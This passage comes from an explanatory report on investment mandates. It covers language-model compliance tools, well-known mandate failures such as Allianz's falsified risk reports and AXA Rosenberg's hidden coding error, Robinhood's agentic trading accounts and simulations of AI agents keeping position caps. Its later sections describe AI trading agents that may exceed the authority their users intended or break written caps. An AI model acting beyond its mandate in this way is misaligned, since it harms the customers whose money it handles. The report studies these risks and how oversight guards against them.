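Risks that are missing from the data are harder still to check. Unlisted buildings have no daily prices, so NBIM estimates their risk with a model from the data company MSCI. Property is the largest source of the fund's forecast tracking error. On its own, it would have produced a tracking error of 0.31 percentage points at the end of 2025, compared with 0.37 for the whole fund. If the model is wrong, the fund's forecast will be wrong even if it is calculated correctly.

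NBIM's property investments also show that a manager can comply with its mandate and still do poorly. They reduced the fund's relative return by 0.46 percentage points in 2025, and the executive board said it was not satisfied with the long-term results. NBIM broke no limit, but it made bad use of the discretion the ministry had given it to invest in property.

### Language models as compliance tools

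Fund companies have started to use AI in this work, though less than in research. *AI in asset management operations moves beyond fixing errors faster* (Randall, 2026) cites a Mercer survey in which 55% of asset managers had built AI into at least one investment process, mostly in areas such as research. Randall also describes a framework that the Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade body, published in October 2026. The framework advises firms to pick one recurring problem, such as trades that fail to settle, and test whether AI improves on current results.

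*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) provides some of the most direct measurements. In some tasks, language models were given a portfolio and a list of limits, and asked which limits the portfolio broke. In others, they turned a written description of a mandate into settings for portfolio software, or proposed trades to restore compliance. The table gives average scores out of 1 for eight models. The researchers excluded a ninth because it failed every task.

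| Task | Unaided | With instructions the model wrote itself | With expert instructions and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find breaches | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Turn a mandate into settings | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Propose corrective trades | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

These scores give partial credit, so 0.78 does not mean that the models missed 22% of breaches. Some of the shortfall came from answers in the wrong format, and the models were from an older generation, such as GPT-5.4. But the scoring in the second row is too lenient for compliance work. A number counted as correct if it was within 20% of the right one, so a model that coded a 5% cap as 5.9% would have lost no marks.

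An ordinary program produced the correct answers in the first task by calculating each limit. A firm with the holdings and limits in a database has no reason to use a language model for this arithmetic. A model is more useful earlier, for extracting facts and rules from text.

Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) tested this step for Germany's central bank in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*. The bank accepts a security as collateral only if it meets certain criteria, and the evidence may be scattered over hundreds of pages. The researchers used a simplified list of six criteria, including the currency, the type of interest payment and whether other creditors get paid first. The better of two models correctly classified 84% of documents, compared with 60% for an earlier system. The model identified 82% of the eligible securities, and 91% of those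 it marked as eligible were eligible.

Hamotskyi and colleagues describe the system as cautious, because one wrong answer on any of the six criteria leads to rejection. The model recognised each criterion in 89% to 100% of eligible documents, but multiplying the six rates gives only 80%. About 71% of the documents were eligible to begin with, which makes the 91% figure less reassuring. Between one in nine and one in five ineligible securities got through, depending on which published figures one starts from. That is too many for a check without human review. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

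A model that writes the compliance code can do more lasting damage than one that misreads a single document. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that a system which executes rules perfectly will get the same wrong result every time if a rule is coded wrongly. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four statements into code. One translation worked. The other three ran and looked plausible, and the researchers accepted them until they found the errors while preparing the paper. Four examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show why running without an error message is weak evidence that code is correct.

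When Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance-to-Code*, asked models to turn Chinese financial regulations into Python, one model mistakenly treated any change in a company's total capital as an issue of bonus shares. Another tested data fields that might not exist, ignored a column that held the required figure, and too readily assumed compliance when disclosures were missing. In more recent work, the model checks and revises its own code, but *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) still describes translating legal provisions into formal rules as error-prone.

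In *OpenPM* (2026), a model converts a client's description of their needs into fixed limits. If the description is contradictory or the model has low confidence, the system flags it and applies a "balanced" setting, which caps each company at 10%, compared with 5% under the conservative setting. A cautious client who described their needs badly could therefore get a cap twice as high as the one they needed, unless someone acted on the flag.

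The Wolfram Language paper's proposed remedy is to have the model draft the code and people test it against cases with known answers. For the 5% cap, the cases would include the carmaker's subsidiary, the options, two open orders that exceed the cap only together, and a sale that reduces a holding from 6% to 5.5%. Another should be a security with no issuer in the database, which the code must refer to a person instead of approving.

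## How have mandates failed?

A compliance check compares a figure with a limit, so it fails if the parties disagree about what the limit means or if someone supplies a wrong figure. A manager can also keep to a limit and still defeat its purpose. There are well-documented cases of all three, and the clients recovered very different shares of their losses.

### Unilever's downside tolerance

In the 1990s Mercury Asset Management ran about £1 billion for the pension fund of Unilever, the consumer goods company. According to Euromoney's *Fund management*, Unilever asked Mercury to beat its benchmark by 1%, with a "downside tolerance" of 3%. PLANSPONSOR's *Unilever, Merrill Come to Terms on Landmark Suit* reports that the fund trailed its benchmark by 10.5% between January 1997 and March 1998. (Another press report applies the 10.5% only to the fund's £600 million of UK shares, but Unilever's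 claim of £130 million fits the larger sum better.)

The shortfall was visible in the returns. Much of it came from the UK shares, which Alistair Lennard managed. Unilever sued Merrill Lynch, which had since taken over Mercury, for negligence. In court, Unilever's side portrayed Lennard as a "wild card" who had taken much larger positions in industrial companies, and against banks, than his colleagues. Merrill blamed extraordinary market conditions and claimed £580,000 in unpaid fees. It also argued that Unilever had known how Mercury worked and shared the responsibility.

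The case raised the question of whether a tolerance guarantees a result. If it does, the manager owes compensation whenever the shortfall exceeds 3%. Hardly any manager could safely accept that while trying to beat the benchmark by 1%, because only a near copy of the benchmark is sure to stay close to it. The tolerance makes more sense as a limit on risk, which requires the manager to hold a portfolio that is unlikely to fall more than 3% behind, although the 1% target and 3% tolerance alone don't determine how unlikely.

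If both numbers are annual and results are normally distributed around the 1% target, a client who accepts a shortfall of more than 3% in one year out of six allows a tracking error of about 4%. For a client who accepts it in only one year out of twenty, the tracking error would have to stay near 2.4%. A manager at 4% would trail by 10.5% or more in about one in 230 fifteen-month periods, and a manager at 2.4% in fewer than one in 100,000. So either Mercury took more risk than the tolerance implied, or markets behaved very differently from these assumptions. Merrill's defence relied on the second explanation. That is not absurd, since Norway's oil fund also suffered a shortfall in 2008 that was very unlikely according to its risk forecasts.

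The evidence about Mercury's supervision was more damaging. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that Carol Galley, the executive who had appointed Lennard, conceded that a report had criticised him severely. She also said the firm had introduced more formal risk controls only after the poor results. In later testimony, Just Food reported, she admitted that she had not told Unilever when she stopped managing its fund herself. LACERA's template would have required the manager to disclose a change in senior staff within three business days.

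Just Food reported that the judge asked Merrill's head of risk whether he was arguing that a better driver is more justified in going at 90 miles an hour instead of 70. If the tolerance is a limit on risk, a manager's skill should not justify exceeding it. A client who cannot tell from decades of returns whether a manager is skilled also has no way to decide which managers deserve a higher limit.

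The parties settled in December 2001, after 28 days in court, so the court never ruled on the question. Merrill did not admit liability. The terms are secret, but PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) put the settlement at around £70 million. On a £1 billion account, falling 10.5% behind the benchmark costs £105 million, of which £75 million lies beyond the 3% tolerance. The reported settlement is close to that £75 million, but this may be a coincidence.

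The law firm CMS regretted the lack of a judgment, which might have clarified what investment managers owe their clients. Many people expected other pension funds to sue, but according to a later CMS article, only that of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, which also settled with Mercury, reportedly recovered money. An asset owner can avoid such a dispute by specifying what happens when a manager reaches the tolerance for underperformance. For example, the mandate could require a manager who falls 3% behind the benchmark to report within a week and keep forecast tracking error below 2% until the client agrees otherwise.

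### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

AXA Rosenberg invested with a computer model created by Barr Rosenberg. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* reports that senior managers learned in June 2009 that an error in the model's code had disabled one of the key components for managing risk. A senior official told others to keep quiet about it. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that the firm took five months to fix the error and told clients only in April 2010, after the SEC had begun examining the problem.

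The SEC's fraud case concerned the hidden error and did not depend on whether any account had exceeded a numerical cap. But an error like this can make a cap useless. In the earlier example of 25 correlated positions, a program that mistakenly ignored the correlations would calculate a tracking error of 1.5% instead of 3.6%. Under a 2% limit, the pre-trade check would approve the portfolio, and the client's report would repeat the wrong figure. The client could detect the error only by having someone else measure the risk with a different model.

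AXA Rosenberg's clients lost $217 million, about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion that the firm managed at the end of 2009. They would have struggled to notice so small a loss because their returns normally differ from the benchmark by several percentage points a year. The firm said that the consultancy Cornerstone Research calculated how much each client should receive.

The firm repaid the full amount and paid a $25 million penalty. The SEC announced that Barr Rosenberg paid another $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The firm also agreed to pay $65 million to settle an investor lawsuit led by four pension funds.

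Losing clients probably cost the firm more than the penalty. Its assets had fallen by $41 billion to $29 billion by June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. At a fee of just 0.25% a year, that fall would reduce annual revenue by about $100 million. The risk of such losses gives managers a strong reason to avoid errors, but also a reason to hide them.

The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes the enforcement actions as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. It also mentions a senior executive who played a limited part in the concealment but argued that the chief executive should be told. A firm can make concealment harder by letting such a person report directly to clients or an independent board. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, reported its benchmark error to the ministry and the bank's supervisors.

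### Allianz's altered risk reports

Allianz Global Investors US, part of the German insurer Allianz, sold a strategy called Structured Alpha to about 114 institutional investors, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, according to the SEC (2022). The funds held shares or bonds and used them as collateral to trade options, mainly on the S&P 500. The strategy performed well until March 2020 (SEC, *In the Matter of Allianz Global Investors U.S. LLC*, 2023).

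An investor who sells an option receives a payment immediately but may owe far more if the market moves sharply. Buying other options can limit the loss but costs money. A fund that buys too little protection can therefore look better than a properly hedged one for a few years, until markets fall.

Allianz had promised risk management and hedging. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2022), Allianz later admitted that between 2014 and 2020 it and its portfolio managers had understated the risk of losses and exaggerated the independent oversight of the funds. The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, found that the deception included manipulated reports.

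Suppose an investor will stay in such a fund only if the investor would lose no more than 15% in a severe market fall. The manager's calculation shows a loss of 40%, but the report to the investor shows 12%. The investor's check finds no breach, and checking daily instead of monthly would make no difference. An outside specialist with a list of the fund's options could recalculate the loss, but only if the list came from the custodian or the brokers rather than the manager.

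The March 2020 crash exposed the fraud. Bloomberg's *Allianz Fund Collapse Ends in Guilty Plea, $5.8 Billion Deal* puts the losses at $7 billion. MFDF's *Allianz Agrees to Pay Over $1 Billion to Resolve SEC Charges* (2022) reports that the managers then lied to SEC staff, and that the SEC's head of enforcement said the fraud would have gone undetected without the persistence of the agency's lawyers. He had an interest in praising his own staff, but a large loss in a crash does not prove fraud, since many honest funds lost money that month.

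The US firm pleaded guilty to securities fraud. It agreed to a criminal fine of $2.3 billion, an SEC penalty of $675 million and more than $5 billion in restitution and repaid profits. The authorities counted some payments towards more than one of these amounts, and Bloomberg gives the total as $5.8 billion. Allianz also agreed to sell most of its US fund business.

Investors recovered so much because the parent company could afford to pay. Structured Alpha's fees, about $550 million according to Axios' *Allianz settles charges with SEC for $1 billion* (2022), would have covered only 8% of the losses. A client of a small independent firm could win the same case and recover very little, so an asset owner should check a manager's capital and insurance as well as the liability clause.

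### Woodford's unlisted companies

Neil Woodford was one of Britain's best-known fund managers when he opened the Woodford Equity Income fund in 2014. It was a UCITS fund, and investors could withdraw their money within four business days. UK rules allowed it to hold no more than 10% of its assets in unlisted securities. Link, the company legally responsible for the fund, had delegated the investment decisions to Woodford's firm under a contract that also required the firm to manage liquidity appropriately, so that the fund could sell enough assets in time to pay investors who left.

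Most of what is publicly known about the fund's decline comes from the *Decision Notice* (2025) that the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), issued against the firm. Woodford and his firm dispute the FCA's findings.

In April 2017 Woodford began moving the fund from large international companies towards smaller British ones. Performance soon deteriorated and investors withdrew money. He met the withdrawals mainly by selling shares that were easy to sell, which made up 87% of sales over the year to July 2018.

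Withdrawals made the 10% limit on unlisted securities harder to keep. The fund shrank from £10.1 billion in May 2017 to £3.6 billion two years later. Unlisted holdings that stayed at £900 million would have risen from 9% of the fund to 25% over that period. The firm stopped investing in unlisted securities in August 2017, but the fund still exceeded the limit three times between November 2017 and March 2018, in what were probably passive breaches.

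The firm then told four of its unlisted companies that it could give them no more money unless they listed the shares the fund held. All four listed on a small exchange in Guernsey, and a fifth company listed shares on another exchange. The listed shares no longer counted towards the limit, but they were no easier to sell. The only trade the Guernsey exchange recorded in the four companies was between two funds that Woodford's firm managed. Link still had to estimate the shares' value because there was no market price.

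| Share of the fund | May 2017 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, counted towards the 10% limit | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Listed, but without a usable market price | 0.2% | 12.4% |
| Total | 8.8% | 21.5% |

The first row looks stable, but the total more than doubled. Some of the increase came from another £83 million that the fund invested in three of the five companies around the time of the listings or afterwards.

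The firm also had its own liquidity limits, one of which required it to be able to sell at least 20% of the fund within 20 days, with a warning at 25%. When the figure fell below 25% in August 2018, a member of the risk staff wrote that if it got worse without any action, it would be "hard to argue we’re meeting our COLL liquidity obligations", meaning the FCA's rules. In September the firm stopped applying this limit.

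A second limit allowed no more than 70% of the fund to be in holdings that would take more than 30 days to sell. In October 2018 Link and the firm changed the calculation to count trades on all exchanges and to average trading over twelve months. The figure immediately fell from 75.6%, which was above the limit, to 65.6%, although the fund held the same assets.

The calculation also assumed that the fund could sell as many shares each day as the whole market normally traded. If the fund owned 10 million shares in a company and 500,000 changed hands daily, it could sell them all in 20 days under this assumption, so the whole holding counted as saleable within 30. At a more realistic quarter of daily trading, the fund would need 80 days and could sell only 37.5% of the holding in the first 30.

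Woodford complained, with some justification, that the model was too strict because it classified a whole holding by the time needed to sell the last share, when a fund can usually sell part of it sooner. But when the FCA corrected for this and also assumed that the fund's sales could make up a quarter of daily trading, the hard-to-sell part reached 74% of the fund in May 2019. Link had believed the two simplifications would cancel out, but they did not.

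Link had warned the firm about liquidity since November 2017, and kept asking for a more liquid portfolio after agreeing to the new calculation. In April 2019 the fund exceeded the 70% limit three times even on that calculation. That month, the firm told a large investor that while the portfolio stayed within its liquidity limits, "we are comfortable and are not actively seeking to improve liquidity".

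On 31 May 2019 Kent County Council asked to withdraw its £237 million, or 6.5% of the fund. Link suspended all withdrawals on 3 June, when the fund could sell only 8% of its assets within seven days. Paying the council would have put the fund one percentage point over the 70% limit. The limit was clearly too loose, since the fund could still almost meet it on the day withdrawals were suspended.

The fund never reopened. By July 2025 its liquidators had returned £2.56 billion, about £1 billion less than the fund's value at suspension. That gap is not an exact measure of the harm, because some of it would have arisen anyway if the companies did badly. The FCA (2024) found that Link had failed to supervise Woodford's firm properly. The FCA secured £230 million from Link for investors, according to its announcement of the fines.

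The FCA also decided to fine the firm £40 million and Woodford £5.9 million, and to ban him from managing money for ordinary savers. Both took their cases to the Upper Tribunal, and their lawyers say the decisions have no effect until it rules, according to Financial Planning Today. *Star fund manager Woodford faces year wait to appeal UK fine* (Coyle and Gerace, October 2025) reported that he would probably wait more than a year for a hearing. The findings remain provisional. In June 2026 the FCA announced a separate civil claim over Woodford's new subscription website, which it accuses of giving investment advice without authorisation. The company behind the site rejects that description, according to *We do not accept the FCA's characterisation* (Grice, 2026).

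### Which of these were breaches?

| Case | Written term | Did the manager break it? | Figures available to the client or supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilever | Downside tolerance of 3% | Disputed, with no ruling | Accurate returns |
| AXA Rosenberg | No numerical limit at issue | The firm hid a fault in its risk controls | Wrong by accident, then left uncorrected |
| Allianz | Promised hedging and oversight | Yes, the firm admitted fraud | Falsified |
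| Woodford | At most 10% unlisted, and appropriate liquidity | The 10% limit briefly; the liquidity duty according to the FCA | Correct on the 10% limit, but too favourable on liquidity |

The FCA wants to penalise Woodford's firm for a period starting on 31 July 2018, almost five months after the fund last exceeded the 10% limit. The regulator therefore relies on a standard of judgement, the duty to act with skill and care. If the mandate had contained only the hard limit, Link would have had much weaker grounds to object to the Guernsey listings. Link could also have used a better hard limit, such as one that counted every asset without a regular market price. But a manager under pressure might have looked for a gap in that definition, so the general duty would still have been useful.

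Clients of AXA Rosenberg and Allianz needed data and calculations from someone other than the manager. More frequent checks would have done little for them, because the manager controlled the figures. Link had the information and recognised the problem, but it did not force Woodford's firm to change the portfolio. An independent supervisor is of limited use if it lets the manager renegotiate a limit that is about to bind. A mandate can reduce this risk by requiring the old and new calculations to run side by side for several months, with the stricter result applying. In April 2019 Link insisted on keeping the existing limits while it tested another proposal from the firm, but the fund closed within two months.

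### What clients recovered

AXA Rosenberg's clients did best, recovering the full calculated loss. Allianz's investors received more than $5 billion against losses of about $7 billion. Unilever got roughly half of its claim, and Link's £230 million covers less than a quarter of the shortfall left by Woodford's fund.

Part of the explanation is that some losses are much easier to calculate. An expert can estimate what a model would have bought without a coding error. Nobody can say with the same confidence which shares a prudent manager would have chosen for Unilever in 1997. The judges in the DNB case had a similar problem, because they had no market price for a barely active fund. Regulators also have a simpler case when a manager conceals something, because they can prove that the manager knew about it and hid it, and don't have to prove that an investment was imprudent.

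Asset owners with separate accounts cannot be locked in by another client's withdrawal, a further protection that Woodford's investors lacked. They may still have trouble selling unlisted shares, but they can dismiss the manager and take the time they need to sell. Woodford's fund sold its most liquid assets to pay the investors who left early, which left those who stayed with the rest.

### The failures nobody hears about

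Lawsuits and regulators' orders are a biased sample of mandate failures, because cases rarely become public without a large loss. Suppose 100 managers with no skill run a tracking error of 6%, although their clients agreed to 3%. In a given year about 50 of them will beat the benchmark, and only about five will trail it by more than 10 percentage points. If only the clients of those five sue, the other 95 breaches stay out of the public record, and some of those managers will win new business.

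Wealthy defendants are probably overrepresented too, because suing a firm that cannot pay wastes money. Managers also compensate clients privately for small active breaches, and the parties kept the settlement terms secret even in the widely publicized Unilever case. Cases in which a mandate prevented a disaster are even harder to find, because a blocked trade leaves no loss to investigate.

These cases therefore cannot show the relative frequency of fraud, honest error and disputes over wording. If other large investors published records of their incidents, as Norway's oil fund does, and included breaches that made money, researchers could estimate how often each kind of failure occurs.

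## What limits bind AI systems that trade for others today?

The managers in those cases were firms that a client could question, dismiss and sue. An AI capital allocator is an AI system that decides how money is invested and can place the orders or have them placed. It is not a legal person, so a limit can bind it only through software that blocks its orders or through a company or person responsible for them.

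In late 2026, AI systems that trade for others had direct authority over little money. Most investment firms used AI, but people usually still decided what to buy or sell. At Robinhood, the US brokerage that has gone furthest in letting AI agents trade for ordinary customers, the agents' accounts held about 0.06% of customers' assets.

### AI inside investment firms

Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February 2026 and found that 55% had built AI into an investment process. Another 27% were running pilots and 18% had done neither, according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026). These are shares of firms, not of money or decisions, so a firm with 50 strategies belongs to the 55% even if it only uses a language model to summarise company reports for one of them. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* warns asset owners that "powered by AI" can mean anything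 from basic automation to models that influence live portfolios.

The survey found that firms made little use of AI in portfolio construction or trade execution. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) accordingly describes AI as mainly a way to make people more productive. Corporate Adviser's *AI more integrated than ever into asset management investment approach* reports that 91% of the firms planned to use more AI within a year, but a firm can do that without giving AI more authority.

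An ordinary mandate works well for AI that only advises. The manager is responsible for the trade whatever prompted it, and a manager who buys shares based on an unchecked AI summary may have failed to meet the standard of care.

Some firms select portfolios with a model and supervise the result. AXA Rosenberg did this long before language models existed. Bridgewater Associates, a US hedge fund firm, opened a fund in July 2024 with about $2 billion and said machine learning would be the main basis for the fund's decisions. Bridgewater is still the legal manager, so the fund's investors can hold a regulated firm responsible for what the model does.

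Human sign-off adds less protection than it appears to if the reviewer has too little time to assess each trade. Someone who must review 300 proposed trades in an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is enough to notice an absurd order but not to judge whether a sensible-looking one is a good investment.

Brokerages may soon remove some of these approvals. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, some brokerages were exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders with varying levels of human oversight.

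### Robinhood's agentic accounts

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI programs use outside data and services. The agent can trade only with money the customer deposits in a separate account. The customer gets a notification of each trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

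At first agents could only buy shares and sell those they held. By July they could also trade options, and Robinhood planned to add crypto, according to The Information. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by then, mostly to experiment. Some compared the agent's results with their own or had several agents compete.

In September Robinhood announced agents that are built into its app and need no technical setup. The customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the rollout would reach all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers, but Robinhood limited it to eligible customers in the US. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let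 customers connect agents through MCP.

By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). Roberts describes these uses as agents "transacting", which greatly overstates the trading. The total works out at about 200 uses per customer per day, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for looking up a share price, checking a balance and finding a company's ticker symbol, as well as one for placing an order. Robinhood has not said how many of the 30 million uses were trades.

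The amount of money is a better measure of the agents' authority. Chief executive Vlad Tenev put it at more than $250 million in October, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to a Chinese transcript of the earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 for each of the 150,000 customers, compared with nearly $14,000 for the average Robinhood customer. Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a percentage fee, had attracted $1.6 billion by April.

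### Approvals and discretion

An agent that needs the customer's approval for every trade has no discretion and is closer to an adviser that fills in the order form. The customer delegates discretion only by turning off the approval requirement.

At the launch in May, whether an agent asked first depended largely on the customer's instructions to it. Robinhood's guide warned that an agent told to act without approval could place trades without confirmation. The agents built into the app have an approval setting, which is on by default and which the customer can change at any time. A setting in the brokerage's software is much stronger than an instruction to the agent, since it does not rely on the agent to obey. (Simulated tests of how well AI agents obey a written mandate are the subject of the next section.)

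Robinhood customers own the assets, so it is reasonable to let them waive approval. But at an investment firm, someone outside the trading desk lifts a block and records why. A Robinhood customer can waive approval alone, perhaps after a week of good returns, and has an obvious reason to, because an agent that must wait for approval cannot trade while the customer sleeps.

### Compared with an institutional mandate

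| Term | Institutional mandate | Robinhood agentic account |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A defined pool, which the client can enlarge or reduce | The balance of a separate account |
| Permitted assets | Those in the client's guidelines | Those Robinhood supports for agents |
| Benchmark | An index, with regular reports against it | None required |
| Risk limits | Caps on companies and sectors, often a tracking-error limit | An optional limit on the size of each trade |
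| Approval | For exceptional trades | For every trade by default, but the customer can switch it off |
| Monitoring | Manager's compliance staff, custodian and client | The customer, using the activity feed |
| Standard of care | That of a prudent professional | None accepted by Robinhood for the agent's decisions |
| Ending it | At once or on short notice | At once |

The account's strongest protection is the cap on how much money the agent can use. An agent restricted to buying shares with $1,000 cannot lose more than $1,000, even if it misunderstands everything the customer wrote. Nobody has to measure risk to enforce the cap.

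Options weaken this protection. Shares in a large company rarely lose all their value, but an option can expire worthless within days, so the customer is much more likely to lose the whole balance. Robinhood's general risk warning states that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the balance no longer caps the loss if an agent may use them. Robinhood decides which assets agents can trade, and a customer who set up an account for shares in May could not have known what the agent would be able to trade by the autumn.

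Little stops an agent from taking concentrated positions within the balance. Roberts reports that a customer can limit the size of each trade. Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 and sets the limit at $100. The agent can still buy $100 of the same company's shares ten times. If the shares then fall by 40%, the customer loses $400. With a 5% cap on each company, the customer would lose $20. The customer can tell the agent to diversify, but Robinhood has announced no control that would reject an order for breaking that instruction. One of its tools simulates an order and returns warnings before the trade, but a separate tool places the order.

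A limit on each trade doesn't limit the number of trades either. Suppose buying and then selling a share costs 0.1% of the money traded, because the buying price is slightly higher than the selling price. An agent with no skill that buys and sells with the whole account 20 times a day would lose about 2% a day, and half the money in 35 trading days.

Robinhood has a reason to welcome frequent trading. It charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for sending them customers' orders, and trading produced most of its revenue in early 2026. The Information points out that payments on agents' orders could be lower if trading firms find those orders less profitable to handle. Robinhood would still gain if the agents traded enough. LACERA, by contrast, forbids its managers to send orders to an affiliated broker.

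Data subscriptions can also cost a lot relative to such small accounts. Most of the subscriptions Robinhood announced for its agents cost about $10 a month after a free trial, and the most expensive costs $30. On a balance of $1,700, that is about 7% and 21% a year. The agent would have to beat a cheap index fund by roughly that much to cover the subscription.

Without a benchmark, the customer may not notice that the account is trailing the market. If the account gains 12% in a year when the market gains 15%, the app still shows a profit. Contests between agents are no substitute for a benchmark, because results over short periods depend mostly on luck. Suppose a customer runs five agents that have no skill and trade independently, each with a tracking error of 20% a year. After three months, the best of them would on average be about 12 percentage points ahead of the market.

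### A reliable record that nobody has to check

Robinhood holds the assets and records the trades, so an agent cannot send the customer false figures the way Allianz's managers sent investors false risk reports. The owner of a separate account has to arrange and pay for a custodian to get this protection, but Robinhood's customer does not.

However, Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents. If a trade or payment looks wrong, its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, but nobody routinely checks the portfolio against the customer's wishes unless the customer does. Robinhood also warns that AI-driven strategies can be hard to follow or stop in real time. Disconnecting the agent prevents new orders, but the shares and options it already bought can still lose money.

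Robinhood's customers have always been free to put their whole balance into one company, with no benchmark or outside monitor. Pension trustees need guidelines partly because they invest other people's money, and a 33-page contract would make little sense for $1,700. An agentic account also has a safeguard that ordinary self-directed trading lacks, since the agent cannot access the rest of the customer's money. The comparison with self-directed trading is weaker when the agent can trade without approval, because the customer no longer makes the decisions that would justify leaving out the limits.

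### Who is liable?

Suppose a customer with approvals off tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, and it buys $2,000 worth. If the shares fall by 10% before the customer notices, the extra $1,800 of shares will have lost $180. Under an institutional mandate this would be an active breach, and the manager would normally cover the loss. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all risk for orders the agent places.

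Robinhood told Roberts that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asks the internet or a friend. That is plausible for an outside agent that the customer chose and connected, but less convincing for one inside Robinhood's app, where Robinhood selects the available models, supplies the tools and charges for their use. An agent may also have permission to place the order, which a friend normally does not have.

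Roberts considers it unclear who would be liable. That probably depends on whether a court or regulator treats the built-in agent as an investment adviser. If so, the disclaimer would not settle the question, because the US Investment Advisers Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with it. Robinhood already runs its automated investing service through a registered adviser, which owes its clients a fiduciary duty. Customers of that service may have very different rights from customers of an agent if something goes wrong, even if software chooses similar portfolios for both.

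### What regulators ask

FINRA, which oversees US brokerages under the SEC, covered AI agents in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), published about five months before Robinhood opened to AI agents. FINRA warned that agents may act without human validation or exceed the authority the user intended to give, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). For generative AI in general, FINRA described monitoring that includes logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people check regularly for errors.

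These records would help after a dispute. In the Ford example, the log would show whether the customer typed $2,000 or the agent misread $200. The model version matters because an update can change how an agent trades even if its instructions stay the same. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A new trader would probably question an order ten times the usual size, even if no rule required it.

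DLA Piper (2025) points out that FINRA says only that firms "may want to consider" certain measures for AI agents. Existing supervision rules still bind brokerages, and DLA Piper infers that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing where a firm relies on generative AI. That expectation suits agents a brokerage runs itself better than those its customers bring, since the brokerage may see an outside agent's orders but not the reasoning behind them. These rules and suggestions do not cap positions or require a benchmark.

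In the UK, the FCA's board asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), predicts that AI will execute decisions "within agreed parameters", which is similar to a mandate. It says full autonomy is unlikely to fit the current rules or be acceptable to British society. It also warns that as firms and consumers delegate more, the danger shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the whole system, and says the FCA should have its own AI tools to detect this.

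Roberts raises a similar possibility, that many agents might buy or sell the same asset at once. With $250 million between them, Robinhood's agents could hardly move the share price of a large company, though they might move that of a very small one. The risk would grow if the agents had more money to trade, especially if most customers used the same few models and gave them similar instructions.

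In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to keep the UK's two main regimes on responsibility and clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. One makes named senior managers accountable for their part of a firm, and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A British firm that ran its own trading agent would therefore find it hard to pass all responsibility to the customer, as Robinhood tries to do in its terms.

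These duties apply to firms that the FCA regulates, and a company that only supplies the AI model may not be one of them. The FCA planned to review the boundary of its authority within three to six months of the July report, so by January 2027 at the latest.

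## Do AI agents follow a written mandate?

A Robinhood customer who has switched off approvals can tell an agent to keep every holding below 5%, but the instruction works only if the agent follows it. In simulations published in 2026, language models kept to a cap like this when designing a new portfolio, but often broke a similar cap when they had to work out how an order would change an existing one.

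### Designing a portfolio from scratch

After *OpenPM* turns a client's description into numerical limits, a language model has to invest within them. Other models first score up to 50 large US companies on news, earnings, price trends and similar evidence. The investing model receives the scores and proposes how to divide $1 million among the companies. Before any simulated order goes out, an ordinary program trims holdings that are too large and removes companies beyond the permitted number. The researchers kept the original proposals, so they could count how many needed correction.

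Five models made 18 proposals each, with a cap of 10% on any one company and a maximum of 20 companies. None of the 90 proposals broke either limit. In 24 of them, the largest holding was exactly 10%, the maximum allowed.

The program also capped each holding according to how easily the shares trade, and it had to cut holdings in 37 of the 90 portfolios to meet these caps. The models were not disobeying instructions, because they had not been told about the caps. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini accounted for 33 of the 37 portfolios. They usually held about ten companies, while the other models held roughly 15 to 20, so their positions were larger and more likely to exceed a cap. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls this kind of override, which the model cannot bypass, the key engineering challenge in controlling trading agents, because it has to stop bad orders without delaying good ones too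 much.

Even with no breaches in 90 trials, the true breach rate could be as high as 3.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the trials were independent. At that rate, an agent that redesigned its portfolio every trading day would break a cap about eight times a year. The evidence is weaker still because all 90 trials used the same decision date and so were not independent.

### Adding to an existing portfolio

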